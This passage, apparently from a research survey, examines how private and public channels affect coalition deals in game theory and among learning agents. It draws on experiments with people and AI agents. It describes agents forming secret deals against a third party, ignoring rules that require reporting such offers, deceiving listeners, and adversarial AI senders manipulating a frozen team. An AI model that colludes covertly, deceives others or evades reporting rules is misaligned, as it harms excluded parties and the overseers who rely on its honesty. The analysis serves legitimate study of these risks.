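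The game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, Blue and Red choose one shape and White chooses the other, so the pair never wins. In the third, everyone picks a shape at random and the pair wins 25 per cent of the time. None of the three is coalition-proof, because Blue and Red can always do better by agreeing on a shape. Suppose they privately agree on a shape, with each equally likely, and White guesses. The pair then wins half the time, and no coalition can improve on the result. This plan is not a Nash equilibrium, because Blue's and Red's choices are not independent. Moreno and Wooders had extended coalition-proofness to cover such plans, and this is the only plan in the game that meets their definition.

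| | Blue and Red choose the same shape | Blue and Red win |
|---|---|---|
| Either unequal Nash equilibrium | 100% | 0% |
| Random Nash equilibrium | 50% | 25% |
| Coalition-proof plan | 100% | 50% |
| Observed in 69 plays | 86% | 45% |

Blue and Red chose the same shape in 59 plays and won 31. This win rate does not differ significantly from 50 per cent, but it does differ from 25 per cent. Moreno and Wooders also considered whether different groups were playing different Nash equilibria, which could make Blue's and Red's choices look coordinated when they were not. No mixture of the three equilibria fitted the results, even allowing for mistakes. The coalition-proof plan did fit, if each player had about a 16 per cent chance of picking a shape at random instead of the intended one.

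Without the allowance for mistakes, ten mismatched pairs would refute the coalition-proof plan. Moreno and Wooders read the transcripts to find out why the pairs had failed to match. In four of the ten cases, one partner seems to have suggested a change of shape at the last minute and left the other unsure what to do. In three, a player chose a different shape from the one agreed. The remaining three pairs ran out of time, misunderstood the game or did not see that matching would help them. In the published transcript, Blue and Red spent most of their time debating whether to tell White the truth about their shape, in the hope that White would suspect a trick. They settled on the circle in the last minute, but Red then chose the square.

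Practice removed most of these errors. In five further sessions, people played three times, each time with new partners. Blue and Red failed to match in 2 of 20 first plays, but in only 1 of 40 later plays.

The experiment is good evidence that two people with a private channel will act together against a third, but weaker evidence about broken agreements. Blue and Red had identical payoffs, so neither could gain by double-crossing the other, and the group had no earlier agreement with White to betray. Moreno and Wooders also ran no sessions without private windows, so it is hard to say how much the privacy contributed. The pair in the three-agent game is fairly similar, because with agent 3 at A neither partner gains by deceiving the other. Unlike Blue and Red, they have a safe alternative, since two agents that do nothing still get 6 each.

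### Punishing the agent that proposes a deviation

A group might try to protect its agreement by making it dangerous to propose breaking it. Heller and Kuzmics (2021) discuss this as an objection to a related idea, communication-proofness, in *Communication, Renegotiation and Coordination with Private Values*. They call an equilibrium communication-proof if, after the players have talked and learned what they can from each other's messages, another round of talk would not let them move to an equilibrium that is better for some and worse for nobody.

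In Heller and Kuzmics's main model, two players each choose left or right. Each player privately knows its value $u$, between 0 and 1, and gets $u$ if both go right, $1-u$ if both go left and 0 if they differ. Heller and Kuzmics show that the communication-proof equilibria are exactly those in which the players always coordinate, choose the action both prefer whenever there is one, and reveal which action they prefer but not how strongly.

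One binary signal from each player is enough for this, which makes collusion harder to prevent. Two firms that want to divide a market by region need only indicate which region each prefers and have a fallback rule for when both prefer the same one. Heller and Kuzmics cite a series of American spectrum auctions in 1997, in which bidders colluded by using the final digits of their bids to show which regions they wanted.

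When everyone knows the payoffs, the communication-proof equilibria are the Nash equilibria that no other Nash equilibrium improves on. In the three-agent game, all-A would pass this test and all-B would fail, the reverse of the coalition-proof result. The results differ because Heller and Kuzmics let the players renegotiate only as a whole group, while Bernheim and colleagues also let any subgroup renegotiate.

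According to the objection, players could keep an equilibrium that fails the test by punishing anyone who proposes a joint deviation. The other player would refuse, and both would switch to an equilibrium that is bad for the proposer. Nobody who expects this will make the proposal.

Heller and Kuzmics give two replies. First, rational players would see that the punishment keeps both of them from something better, and could find a careful way to raise the subject. Second, in populations whose behaviour changes slowly through learning or evolution, players lose nothing by forgetting how to punish proposals that nobody makes. Over time some players will come to ignore proposals or consider them, and once enough do, making proposals becomes worthwhile again. Such an equilibrium may last for a while, but this drift eventually breaks it.

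In the three-agent game, the corresponding rule would protect all-A. Under this rule, an agent that receives a private offer to switch must report it to the third agent, and all three then choose B. An agent that expects the others to follow the rule won't make the offer, since it would then get 3 instead of 6. The punishment is also stable once it begins, because all-B is a Nash equilibrium.

The rule's weak point is agent 2, which receives the offer. It gets 3 if it reports agent 1 and 8 if it keeps quiet and accepts. Agent 2 also can't punish agent 1 by choosing B without telling agent 3, because that is what agent 1 asked for. Heller and Kuzmics' first reply therefore applies fully to agents 1 and 2, which both gain by ignoring the rule, but not to agent 3, which has good reason to want the rule enforced but never sees the offer. To make the rule work, the group would have to reward agents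 for reporting or let agent 3 read the messages itself.

The second reply is weaker when the agents are software. Drift requires responses that change over time, but a developer can write a fixed reporting rule into an agent's code. The agent would then report offers even when accepting them would give it a higher payoff. The argument still holds for an agent that learns from its payoffs.

### Finding the deviation, trusting the partner and foreseeing the response

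Coalition-proof agreements are those that would survive if agents noticed every profitable joint deviation. Noticing them all is easy in the three-agent game, which has seven possible coalitions and eight combinations of choices. Twenty agents can form more than a million coalitions, and the recursive test also requires searching the smaller coalitions inside each one.

Gutierrez, Kowara and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative Concurrent Games*, study how hard such questions become when agents act repeatedly in a changing environment and each has a goal written as a logical formula. They assume that agents can make binding agreements, so they do not have to check whether a coalition would hold together. Even so, the problems they analyse range from PSPACE, where the memory required grows polynomially with the size of the problem, to 3EXPTIME, where the time required can grow triple-exponentially.

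These figures describe the worst case, and they limit an auditor more than a pair of colluding agents. To certify that an agreement is coalition-proof, the auditor has to rule out every self-enforcing deviation, while the pair only has to find one and may do so by trying the obvious candidates. Agents can also overlook a deviation that a full search would reveal, so an agreement that is not coalition-proof may still last.

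The definition also assumes that agents trust each other. In the Manchester experiments on the stag hunt, fewer than half of the players kept a promise that they would have wanted to keep if they had trusted each other. Under step 2, such a plan is self-enforcing. The pair in the three-agent game needs much less trust, but if one partner misunderstands the offer or fails to act on it, the other still gets 4 instead of 6. Experiments are needed to find out whether AI agents carry out such deals.

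Xue (1999), in *Negotiation-Proof Nash Equilibrium*, makes a different criticism, that the definition lets only the members of a deviating coalition revise their choices afterwards. In one of Xue's examples, three players start with payoffs of 2, 2 and 1. Players 1 and 2 can move together to get 3 each, which leaves player 3 with 0. This deviation is self-enforcing by the recursive test. But player 3 can then raise its own payoff to 1 by a change that leaves player 1 with 1 and player 2 with 4, so player 1 will refuse to join the deviation if it looks ahead.

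Farsighted players can also gain from a deviation that the recursive test does not count. In another example, all three players start with a payoff of 2. If players 1 and 2 deviate together, they still get 2 each at first, but player 3's payoff falls to 0. Player 3 then switches to get 1, which raises the other two players' payoffs to 3 and 4. Players 1 and 2 would therefore leave the starting point if they were farsighted, even though it is a strong equilibrium.

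Xue proposes an alternative in which coalitions announce their objections openly before anyone acts, and the others may answer with their own. A coalition then judges its plan by where the whole exchange will end. In the three-agent game, agents 1 and 2 would stay at A because they would foresee agent 3 answering their move with B, which would leave them with 3 each instead of 6. On a private channel, agent 3 gets no chance to answer, and the pair can expect 8 each unless agent 3 already suspects a deal.

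## The view that credibility depends on who hears the message

Under Xue's proposal, agents 1 and 2 would stay at A because they must announce their plan openly and agent 3 can respond. The audience view applies the same idea to messages in general. A promise's credibility depends on who else hears it and on what the sender can tell the others privately. Farrell and Gibbons made this point about a speaker with two listeners, whereas in the three-agent game every agent both sends and receives messages.

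### Public and private messages in the three-agent game

Suppose all three agents read every message before they choose. If agents 1 and 2 announce that they will both choose B and agent 3 believes them, it chooses B too. Agents 1 and 2 then get 3 each instead of 6, so they have no reason to propose the move.

Agent 3 doesn't have to be perfectly attentive. If it switches to B with probability $s$ after the announcement, agents 1 and 2 each expect

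$$8(1-s) + 3s = 8 - 5s,$$

which is more than 6 only if $s$ is below 40 per cent.

The public channel also makes a promise to choose A easier to believe. Each agent has read everything the other two have told each other, so it knows whether they have made a deal. An agent could still switch alone, but it would lose if the others kept to A. Aumann's objection still applies in a weak form, because an agent that has already decided on B gains 1 point if the others believe its promise to choose A.

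Now suppose each pair has a private channel and there is no public one. Agent 3 receives "I will choose A" from both of the others. They would send the same message if they had just agreed on B, since their deal benefits them only if agent 3 stays at A. The message doesn't help agent 3 tell whether there is a deal. If agents believed such promises anyway, agent 1 could promise A to agent 3, offer B to agent 2 and expect 8. Agents that foresee this will disregard promises to choose A, and all three will choose B.

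The private offer to choose B is still useful, because if an agent believes the offer, it does better by choosing B whatever the third agent does.

In *Communication structure and coalition-proofness* (2017), Grandjean, Mantovani and colleagues tested this reasoning on people. Their working paper, *Whom are you talking with?* (2014), explains the theory behind the test. In this theory, an agreement within a group is self-committing if every member who trusts the others wants to keep it, whatever people outside the group do. The agreement is credible if, in addition, no member could gain by following an agreement available in another group they belong to.

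By this definition, a pair in the three-agent game can only agree on B. With only a public channel, the whole group can credibly agree on A. If there are also private channels, any two members can do better by agreeing on B, so the public agreement on A is no longer credible. Its wording and listeners are the same, but each listener now has to consider what the other two may have said to each other in private.

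### Conditions for public talk to work

The argument assumes that all the agents read the messages before they act, so a log that someone reads the next day is not enough. It also assumes that no pair can talk anywhere else, and that every agent knows this. Otherwise the mere suspicion of a secret deal can make agents abandon A.

The agent that stands to lose must also have a response that hurts the pair. Agent 3 can respond by choosing B, which is in its own interest once it expects the others to choose B. When two firms announce that they will cut output, customers who read the announcement may have no such response. An open message board has the same limitation if the agents or people that a plan would harm cannot act on what they read.

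A public channel also prevents a sender from telling different listeners different things. Agents with only one-to-one links can compare what they have heard, but some of them may lie about that too. Abraham, Dolev and Halpern (2018), in *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators*, study when agents can replace a trusted mediator by talking among themselves. Suppose one agent may deviate for its own benefit and another may be malicious. Without cryptography, five agents are in general too few if they have only one-to-one links, but they are enough if they can also broadcast and the group accepts that a deviator might make a very small gain.

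### An experiment with public and private messages

Grandjean and colleagues used a game much like the three-agent game. Three people each chose X or Y, with the following payoffs in euros.

| People choosing Y | Payoff to each person choosing X | Payoff to each person choosing Y |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | – |
| One | 0 | 0 |
| Two | 0 | 16 |
| Three | – | 4 |

All-X and all-Y are both equilibria, and everyone prefers all-X. But when everyone is choosing X, two people can double their payoffs by switching to Y together, so all-Y is the only coalition-proof equilibrium. A person who switches alone gets nothing, so someone who intends to choose Y has no reason to persuade both of the others to choose X. Aumann's objection therefore doesn't apply to a public promise to choose X. In this respect, public talk is more credible here than in the three-agent game, although the pair gains more by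 deviating.

The experiment took place in Berlin in June 2013, with 210 people. Each played eight rounds under one of four conditions, in a different group of three each time. In the conditions with messages, everyone had to send four messages before making a choice, each completing the sentence "I intend to choose action" with X or Y. They could change their answer from one message to the next.

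| Condition | People | Messages at each stage | Share of choices that were X | Groups in which all three chose X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 54 | None | 22% | Almost none |
| Public | 48 | One to both of the others | 65% | 50% in rounds 1–3, 63% in rounds 7–8 |
| Private | 54 | A separate one to each of the others | 21% | Almost none |
| Both | 54 | One public and two private | 15% | Almost none |

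With public messages alone, 23 per cent of groups ended at all-Y. In each of the other conditions, more than half did, and the share rose above 80 per cent in the last two rounds.

In the final exchange before choosing, people publicly promised X 86 per cent of the time in the public condition and more than 80 per cent of the time when they had both channels. Yet they chose X about four times as often in the public condition.

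People mostly kept public agreements when they had no private channel. After the first round, about 80 per cent of the groups in which all three had promised X reached all-X, and groups that had agreed on Y always kept to it. Many of the failures came from a lack of agreement, since one person who announces Y can prevent an agreement on X. If each person independently promises X 86 per cent of the time, all three do so in only about 64 per cent of groups. If 80 per cent of those groups then reach all-X, the success rate is about 51 per cent, close to the actual overall rate.

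In the private condition, the share of people whose last messages promised X to one partner and Y to the other, so that they had to break one promise, rose from 26 per cent in the first round to 54 per cent in the last. When exactly two members of a group had exchanged messages announcing Y, they left the third alone on X between 50 and 60 per cent of the time in the first five rounds, and about 40 per cent after that. With both channels, such pairs did so more often, with a peak above 80 per cent in the fifth round.

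These deals worked because some people believed promises that, according to the theory, they should have ignored. In early rounds, people with private channels who had read only promises of X chose X about 80 per cent of the time, about as often as in the public condition. More than a third still did so in the final rounds. By then, when two people had promised each other X, they put the chance of the other keeping the promise at close to 50 per cent on average. That was far too low to justify X, which is the better choice only if each of the others is at least about 80 per cent likely to choose it. The theory predicted the groups' final outcomes much better than it predicted how individuals would respond to messages.

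The groups with private channels did about as well as the groups without messages, so the private channels removed the benefit of public talk. Each round used new groups, so the experiment doesn't show whether a private channel would break up a group that had kept to X for a long time.

### When members have more than one channel

The Berlin results suggest that a private channel cancels the benefit of a public one. Two experiments with free-form chat found a smaller effect.

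In *Talking Behind Your Back* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2018), three people could each invest up to 10 units in a joint project. The total grew by 80 per cent, and each person then divided a third of it between the other two. Two of the three, the partners, could chat privately. The third could see that they were talking but not what they wrote. The partners used the chat over 95 per cent of the time, and in about half of cases they gave the third person nothing. By the last round, the third person was investing less than 20 per cent of the maximum.

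The partners gained nothing by excluding the third person. If everyone invests fully and divides the returns fairly, each earns 18. If the third person is excluded and invests nothing, the partners still average 18 each. They do better only by deceiving the third person into investing fully and then rewarding only each other, which earns them an average of 27 each and leaves the third person with nothing.

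When Abbink and colleagues added a public chat, the partners divided the proceeds more fairly and the third person invested considerably more, especially if allowed to reply. The partners still talked privately more than 60 per cent of the time, and some encouraged the third person to invest in the public chat while privately planning to keep the proceeds. Public promises therefore had some value despite the private channel, but partners could also use them to mislead the third person. The results may differ from those in Berlin partly because the partners gained nothing by excluding a third person who expected it, while a private deal in Berlin could double a pair's payoff.

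Möllers, Normann and Snyder (2016), in *Communication in Vertical Markets*, studied a supplier that sells to two competing firms. The three earn the most together if the supplier limits how much it sells to both. But the supplier and either firm can gain at the other's expense by secretly agreeing on a larger quantity. Without communication, the total amount offered was far above the monopoly level. Private chats between the supplier and each firm brought it about halfway down to that level, and an open chat among all three brought it almost the whole way. When the three could use both kinds of chat, the total was between those two results, but closer to the one with open chat.

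The open chat protected the agreement from side deals, as the public channel did in Berlin, but here the agreement was a monopoly. In a real market, customers outside the chat would pay more because the firms inside it could trust each other. Public talk helps the people in the channel keep their agreement, whether or not it is good for anyone else.

Negotiation experiments also support this view. Baron, Bowen and Nunnari (2016), in *Durable Coalitions and Communication*, found that coalitions more often included everyone when communication was public and only a majority when it was private. Both kinds made coalitions last longer than they did without communication.

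### Groups that talk only among themselves

*Multi-agent coordination via communication partitions* (Lee, Abate and Wooldridge, 2025) identifies games in which separate conversations work better than letting every agent hear everything. Each agent chooses one of several identical resources, such as servers, and its cost rises with the number of agents using the same one. Each further agent adds at least as much to that cost as the one before. A communication partition divides the agents into groups whose members can talk only to each other. Everyone knows who is in which group, but not what the other groups have agreed.

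Lee and colleagues assume that a group reaches and keeps an agreement if the agreement meets three conditions. It must be envy-free, meaning that all members expect the same cost. It must be credible, which here means that no member can lower its cost by changing only its own choice. And it must be Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other agreement would make some members better off without making any worse off. Because the servers are identical, members treat every way another group might have assigned its agents to the servers as equally likely.

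Suppose three agents each choose one of two servers, and each agent's cost is the number of agents on its server. If all three talk together, they can't meet all the conditions. Putting everyone on one server is envy-free, but each agent would want to move. Putting two agents on one server and one on the other is credible, but the two that share envy the one that doesn't. Lee and colleagues expect such a group to deadlock. If nobody talks and each agent picks at random, all three choose the same server a quarter of the time, and the average total cost is 6.

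If only agents 1 and 2 can talk, they take one server each. Agent 3 joins one of them, and the total cost is always 5, the lowest possible. Agent 3's cost is 2, the same as its expected cost if nobody talked, so the private conversation helps the pair without harming agent 3.

Lee and colleagues prove that, among partitions in which every group can reach an agreement, only balanced ones always minimize the total cost. In a balanced partition, the size of each group is a multiple of the number of servers, except that one group may have fewer members than there are servers. With four agents and three servers, a group of three and a single agent always produce the lowest total cost. A single group of four cannot reach an agreement. Two groups of two can each agree, but a third of the time both pairs choose the same two servers and leave the other one empty.

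The case against large groups depends heavily on the assumption about envy. Three agents could draw lots to decide who gets a server to itself, much as Moreno and Wooders' two firms used random announcements to decide who would enter a market. Lee and colleagues exclude such agreements by requiring a fixed choice for each agent. They also acknowledge that even a small known difference in cost between servers can prevent an envy-free agreement. Their results are theoretical, so they don't show whether agents would deadlock in practice.

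The three conditions also don't cover harm to outsiders. In the three-agent game, the private deal between agents 1 and 2 to choose B meets all three if the pair expects agent 3 to choose A. Whether separate conversations are harmless therefore depends on the game. In the server game, the pair gains by spreading out, which never raises agent 3's expected cost, but in the three-agent game the pair gains only if agent 3 chooses A.

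### Like-minded speakers

Talk can also fail when everyone hears all of it. In *Efficient Communication in Organizations* (Vaccari, 2022), speakers know a fact that a decision-maker does not, and they report on it before the decision. They can lie, but larger lies carry larger penalties, so these messages are not quite cheap talk. Vaccari uses the coalition-proofness test to check whether honest reporting would survive if the speakers could discuss their reports beforehand.

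For example, suppose a director should approve a project only if it won't lose money. Two managers know what the profit will be, and each gains 1 if the director approves. A manager who lies loses the difference between the reported and true profit. The project will lose 0.5. The director approves only if both managers report the same profit and it isn't negative.

If the managers report privately and one of them falsely reports zero, that manager loses 0.5 and the director still rejects the project. If they agree beforehand that both will report zero, the director approves and each manager gains 0.5 after subtracting the loss from lying. Neither wants to back out, because an honest report from either would lead to rejection. The joint lie is therefore self-enforcing, and honest reporting is not coalition-proof.

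Making the managers report publicly, one after the other, doesn't solve the problem. If the first manager reports zero, the second hears this and gains by repeating it. In this example they don't need to plan the lie together, because the first can predict that the second will repeat it. Vaccari proves more generally that public reports in sequence are not both honest and coalition-proof if the speakers are biased in the same direction.

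Public reporting works if the speakers want opposite decisions. Suppose the second manager gains 1 if the director rejects the project. If the first manager reports zero or more, the director approves unless the second reports a loss of at least 1. The second manager would not report such a loss for a project that breaks even or makes a profit, because the lie would cost at least as much as the manager could gain. But if the project will lose 0.5 and the first manager claims it will break even, the second can exaggerate the loss to 1, at a cost of 0.5, and gain 1 from the rejection. The first manager's lie would fail, so both tell the truth. The two managers cannot both gain from a joint lie, and Vaccari shows that this arrangement is a strong equilibrium.

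The result does not carry over directly to messages whose senders lose nothing by lying. Vaccari notes that such speakers cannot convey any information when they all want a different decision from the one that suits the decision-maker. The result also concerns facts, while the promises in the three-agent game concern plans. Still, the managers who talk beforehand resemble the people in Berlin who publicly promised X after privately agreeing on Y. In both cases, the person who loses hears all the public messages but not the private conversation that would explain them.

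When all talk in the three-agent game is public, agent 3 can protect itself because it knows the payoffs and can see what a move to B would do to it. The director hears all the reports but doesn't know the project's true value, so it depends on a speaker who knows it and has a reason to object.

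## The view that trained agents send and heed what training rewarded

The tests in the last three sections depend on what an agent would gain by keeping a promise, joining a deal or responding to a plan it has read. A trained agent may never have worked that out. If reward followed a message during training, the agent becomes more likely to send it again in similar situations, and it keeps acting on the kinds of messages it was rewarded for acting on. It can do both without representing what the other agents want.

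Equilibrium tests can therefore make wrong predictions about such an agent in either direction. Two agents with identical interests may ignore a useful channel because neither happened to use it while the other was responding to it. An agent may go on trusting promises after the senders have lost their reason to keep them. Most of the research is about messages that report private information, because game theory has an exact benchmark for those.

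### How much a biased sender can report

The benchmark is a model that Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published in 1982. A sender observes a number $x$, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and sends a cheap-talk message. The receiver then chooses a number $y$. It wants $y$ to equal $x$ and loses $(y-x)^2$. The sender wants $y$ to exceed $x$ by a fixed bias $b$ and loses $(y-x-b)^2$. For example, an agent that reports how much server time its job needs may always want somewhat more than the job needs.

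The receiver can't take exact reports at face value, because the sender would inflate them. But the sender can credibly report which of a few intervals contains $x$. Suppose $b = 0.1$ and there are two intervals, split at $c$. The receiver answers each message with the midpoint of its interval, $c/2$ or $(1+c)/2$. A sender exactly at the split wants $c + 0.1$, and it must be indifferent between the two answers, so this number has to lie halfway between them:

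$$c + 0.1 = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{c}{2} + \frac{1+c}{2}\right) = \frac{1+2c}{4}, \quad \text{so} \quad c = 0.3.$$

The receiver answers the low message with 0.15 and the high one with 0.65. A sender that observes a value below 0.3 prefers the first answer, and one that observes a higher value prefers the second, so neither wants to lie.

The same indifference condition makes each interval longer than the one below it by $4b$. If the lowest interval has length $\ell$, then $N$ intervals have a total length of $N\ell + 2N(N-1)b$. This total must equal 1 and $\ell$ must be positive, so $N$ intervals are possible only if

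$$2N(N-1)b < 1.$$

With $b = 0.1$, the left side is 0.4 for two intervals and 1.2 for three, so at most two intervals are possible. When $b$ is 0.25 or more, only babbling is possible.

With two intervals, the receiver's expected loss is about 0.031, compared with 0.083 without any message. The sender's expected loss always exceeds the receiver's by $b^2$, because the receiver's answers are right on average. Both would therefore gain from exact reports if the receiver could rely on the sender not to inflate them.

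Garrido-Merchán argues that the bound is a hard limit for learning agents too, because an informative protocol that isn't an equilibrium won't survive training. One recent analysis contradicts this.

### A sender that learns from reward

Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026), in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, replace Crawford and Sobel's rational sender with a simple reinforcement learner. The number $x$ now takes one of $K$ evenly spaced values, called states, and there are as many messages as states. The sender keeps a table with an estimate $Q(x,m)$ of what message $m$ is worth in state $x$. After each round it updates the entry it has just used:

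$$Q_{t+1}(x,m) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_t(x,m) + \alpha\,u_t.$$

Here $u_t$ is the payoff the sender received, and the learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far one payoff moves the estimate. The general Q-learning rule also has a term for future rewards, which is unnecessary because the sender's message doesn't affect the next state.

The sender chooses messages by a softmax rule, which favours high estimates without always picking the highest:

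$$\mu(x,m) = \frac{e^{Q(x,m)/\tau}}{\sum_{m'} e^{Q(x,m')/\tau}}.$$

The lower the temperature $\tau$, the more the rule favours the best message. With a small probability $\varepsilon$, the sender ignores the rule and sends a random message, so every message always has some chance of being sent.

The receiver doesn't learn in the main version of the model. It knows the sender's current probabilities and answers each message with the average of the states that could have produced it. It can't tell whether a particular message was random, and it doesn't try to teach the sender through rewards or punishments. Calvano and colleagues have in mind a rental platform that suggests prices to its hosts, each too small to influence the algorithm alone.

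Suppose the sender and receiver have the same interests and the sender starts by babbling. The receiver always answers 0.5, so in state 0.2 every message has an estimated reward of $-0.09$. Then suppose the sender uses one message slightly more often in low states, and the receiver's answer to it falls to 0.4. In state 0.2 the reward for this message is now $-0.04$. With a learning rate of 0.05, one update raises its estimate to $-0.0875$, and at a temperature of 0.001 the sender becomes about 12 times as likely to choose it in that state as any other single message. The receiver's answer then moves closer to 0.2. In state 0.9 the reward for the same message is $-0.25$, compared with $-0.16$ for the others, so the sender stops using it there.

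Babbling is an equilibrium of this game, but this learner always moves away from it. Farrell and Rabin dismissed babbling because people share a language. Here the sender and receiver start without a shared language and learn one through reward.

### Nearly complete information when interests coincide

Calvano and colleagues prove that if learning settles on a fixed set of message habits, these habits must be highly informative. They measure informativeness as the share of the gain from full information, compared with none, that the sender's messages deliver. With 21 states, this share is at least 98 per cent if the final temperature and random exploration are small.

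The proof rules out habits that a small change could improve. Each message must cover an unbroken run of states. A message that the sender uses only at random gives the receiver no information, so the receiver answers 0.5. That answer is exactly right in the middle state, so the middle state must have its own message. Neighbouring groups of states can differ in size by at most one, because at the edge of a much larger group the sender would do better to use the neighbouring group's message.

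In the worst case these conditions allow, the groups get larger towards the ends of the scale. With 21 states, each side of the middle state has groups of one, two, three and four. The receiver's expected loss is then about 0.0018, compared with 0.0917 without information, which gives the 98 per cent. With more states, the guaranteed share approaches 100 per cent.

In 1,000 simulated runs that started from babbling, the final share ranged from 98.0 to 99.5 per cent. In runs that started from full information, it ranged from 98.5 to 99.7 per cent, so the sender always lost a little precision.

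### Why exploration blurs messages

A learner has to try messages to find out what they are worth, but its experiments also make its messages less reliable. Suppose the sender has a separate message for each of the 21 states, but sends a random one 10 per cent of the time. The receiver answers the message for state 0.1 with

$$0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.14,$$

because some of these messages come from other states. In state 0.1, the sender can do better with the message for state 0.05, which gets an answer of 0.095. It therefore learns to exaggerate, although it wants exactly what the receiver wants. The two states come to share a message, and groups form near the ends of the scale.

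At the end of training in the simulations, only 0.1 per cent of messages are purely random, too few to cause this effect. Calvano and colleagues trace it to the early rounds, when the temperature is high and the sender tries almost every message. The groups that form then can survive after exploration has nearly stopped. When they lowered the temperature very slowly, the sender almost always reached full information.

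A rational sender that shares the receiver's interests has no reason to exaggerate. An observer who saw a trained agent exaggerate might therefore infer a hidden motive, when the only cause was how the agent explored during training.

### Why conflicting interests produce cycles

If the sender's bias is larger than 0.025 in the 21-state version, learning never settles. Calvano and colleagues prove that none of the static equilibria can be a resting point. In an equilibrium with an unused message, the receiver answers that message with roughly 0.5. This is the best answer for a sender whose state is about $0.5 - b$, so the sender starts to use the message. In an equilibrium that uses every message, the sender must use several messages for the same group of states. Small differences in how often it uses each of them then grow until the equilibrium breaks down.

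In the simulations, which use biases of 0.1 and 0.2, states near the top of the scale instead share one or a few messages permanently. Most lower states have separate messages, but the sender keeps changing which message it uses for which state. With a bias of 0.1, for example, a sender in state 0 wants the answer 0.1, so it learns to copy the message for state 0.1. This lowers the receiver's answer to that message, and a sender in state 0.1 then switches to a higher one. Eventually the sender uses the lowest message only at random. The receiver learns nothing about the state from it and answers 0.5, so a sender near state 0.4 starts using it, and the cycle continues.

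The receiver learns a lot from these messages because it knows their current meaning. The sender keeps inflating its reports, but the receiver discounts them just as quickly, and most of the low states still have different messages from one another at any moment. Both agents did considerably better in the simulations than in the best static equilibrium.

Crawford and Sobel's bound applies when messages have a fixed meaning and the sender has no incentive to depart from it. The sender here always has such an incentive, but it changes one estimate at a time. An outsider applying the bound would be right to expect inflated reports, but wrong to infer that the receiver could learn little from them.

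Garrido-Merchán's claim is therefore too strong as a general statement about training, but the counterexample is narrow. Calvano and colleagues study one learner that stores its estimates in a table, whereas a neural network that changes its message for one state usually changes its behaviour in other states too. Their proofs also cover a receiver that learns, but only if it learns much faster than the sender. They conjecture that a slower receiver would get less information and that communication might collapse into babbling. The evidence that cycles are informative comes from simulations, not a proof.

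The model has one sender, one receiver and no coalition, and its messages concern facts. In the three-agent game, a listener must predict what the senders will do, and two of them may have planned it together.

### When both sides learn

Earlier work with two learners seemed to show that self-interested agents couldn't learn to communicate. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) trained pairs of neural networks to divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each agent was given only its own value for each item. The agents alternated for up to ten turns, and either could end the game by accepting the other's last proposal. If they ran out of turns, both got nothing.

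The agents had up to two channels. The first showed each agent the division its partner proposed, which bound the partner if the agent accepted it. The second carried strings of arbitrary symbols and was cheap talk. When each agent earned only the value of its own items, pairs achieved 75 per cent of the maximum joint reward with cheap talk alone, about the same as the 77 per cent they achieved with no communication. They achieved 87 per cent with both channels. Most of their cheap-talk messages repeated a single symbol.

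When Cao and colleagues gave both agents the sum of their rewards, cheap talk raised the agents' joint result from 95 to 99 per cent. They then trained a classifier to predict each agent's hidden values from its messages. Its predictions for the second agent were correct 81 per cent of the time under shared reward, but only 25 per cent under separate reward, where chance was 20 per cent. The first agent's messages were almost uninformative in both cases, so under shared reward the second agent had become the speaker and the first the listener.

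Cao and colleagues thought this failure to communicate agreed with Crawford and Sobel, whom they read as ruling out communication once interests diverge by a finite amount. But Crawford and Sobel's model allows coarse messages for any bias below 0.25. That bound doesn't carry over directly to Cao and colleagues' negotiation game, which is different, but the theory doesn't generally predict that communication will fail under partial conflict. Cao and colleagues also suspected that it failed partly because the agents had no memory of earlier games and so couldn't punish a lie.

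The survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) cites a similar negative result for self-interested agents in games with many steps. *Emergent Communication under Competition* (2021), however, varied the degree of conflict and found that standard learning algorithms could produce communication between partly competing agents, in proportion to how far their interests agreed.

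In *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, Condorelli and Furlan (2023) tested two learners on a version of Crawford and Sobel's game with six states. Both learners kept tables and used softmax rules, like the sender described above. Condorelli and Furlan ran 1,000 simulations at each of 101 levels of bias, and most ended at or very near a Nash equilibrium. Messages became less informative as the bias grew, and at intermediate levels of bias they matched either the most informative equilibrium or the second most informative.

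So two learners settled into equilibrium, while one learner facing a rational receiver cycled. A likely reason is that Condorelli and Furlan let exploration fade to nothing. Once both agents had stopped experimenting, neither would discover that an unused message would now earn a higher reward. Calvano and colleagues kept a small amount of exploration throughout, and their proof that equilibria break down relies on it. Nobody seems to have varied exploration while holding the rest fixed, so this explanation is only an inference. If it is correct, whether an equilibrium test predicts a trained agent's behaviour depends partly on whether the agent is still learning.

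A listener that has stopped learning is also vulnerable to a sender with different goals, as *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) shows in three tasks. A cooperative team first learned to communicate. The researchers then froze the team's behaviour and trained one agent to pursue its own reward on the same channel. That agent learned to send messages that worked against the team. The team had learned to heed the channel when everyone on it shared a goal, and once frozen it couldn't learn to distrust the self-interested agent.

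### How a message earns credit

A cheap-talk message affects the sender's reward only through what a listener does. Garrido-Merchán points out that training can leave a channel unused even when the algorithm works correctly, because babbling is an equilibrium.

In *Cheap Talk Discovery and Utilization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lo, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2023) study a harder case where agents first have to find the channel. A receiver must leave a maze by one of two exits, and only a sender in another room knows which is correct. They can communicate only from working phone booths. The agents share a reward, but they get nothing just for reaching a booth or sending a hint. They get the reward only if both reach a booth, the sender uses a different hint for each exit, and the receiver acts on the hint.

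Lo and colleagues addressed this by adding a reward for being where one agent's actions could change what the other observes. After the agents had found the booths, a second stage of training taught them what the hints meant. This worked better than the existing methods they compared it with. Even agents with the same goal may therefore need the designer's help before they use a channel.

Language models start from human text, so they don't have to invent a vocabulary, but training can still change what they use it for. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes training language-model agents to write structured messages that maximise task performance. This training rewards honest messages only when honesty improves performance.

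### What this implies for joint deviations

None of these studies trains two agents that could profit together at the expense of a third. Condorelli and Furlan suggest that explicit collusion between algorithms may be as worrying as the tacit collusion found in price-setting models, but their game has no one for the algorithms to collude against. What follows is inference, using the three-agent game as the example.

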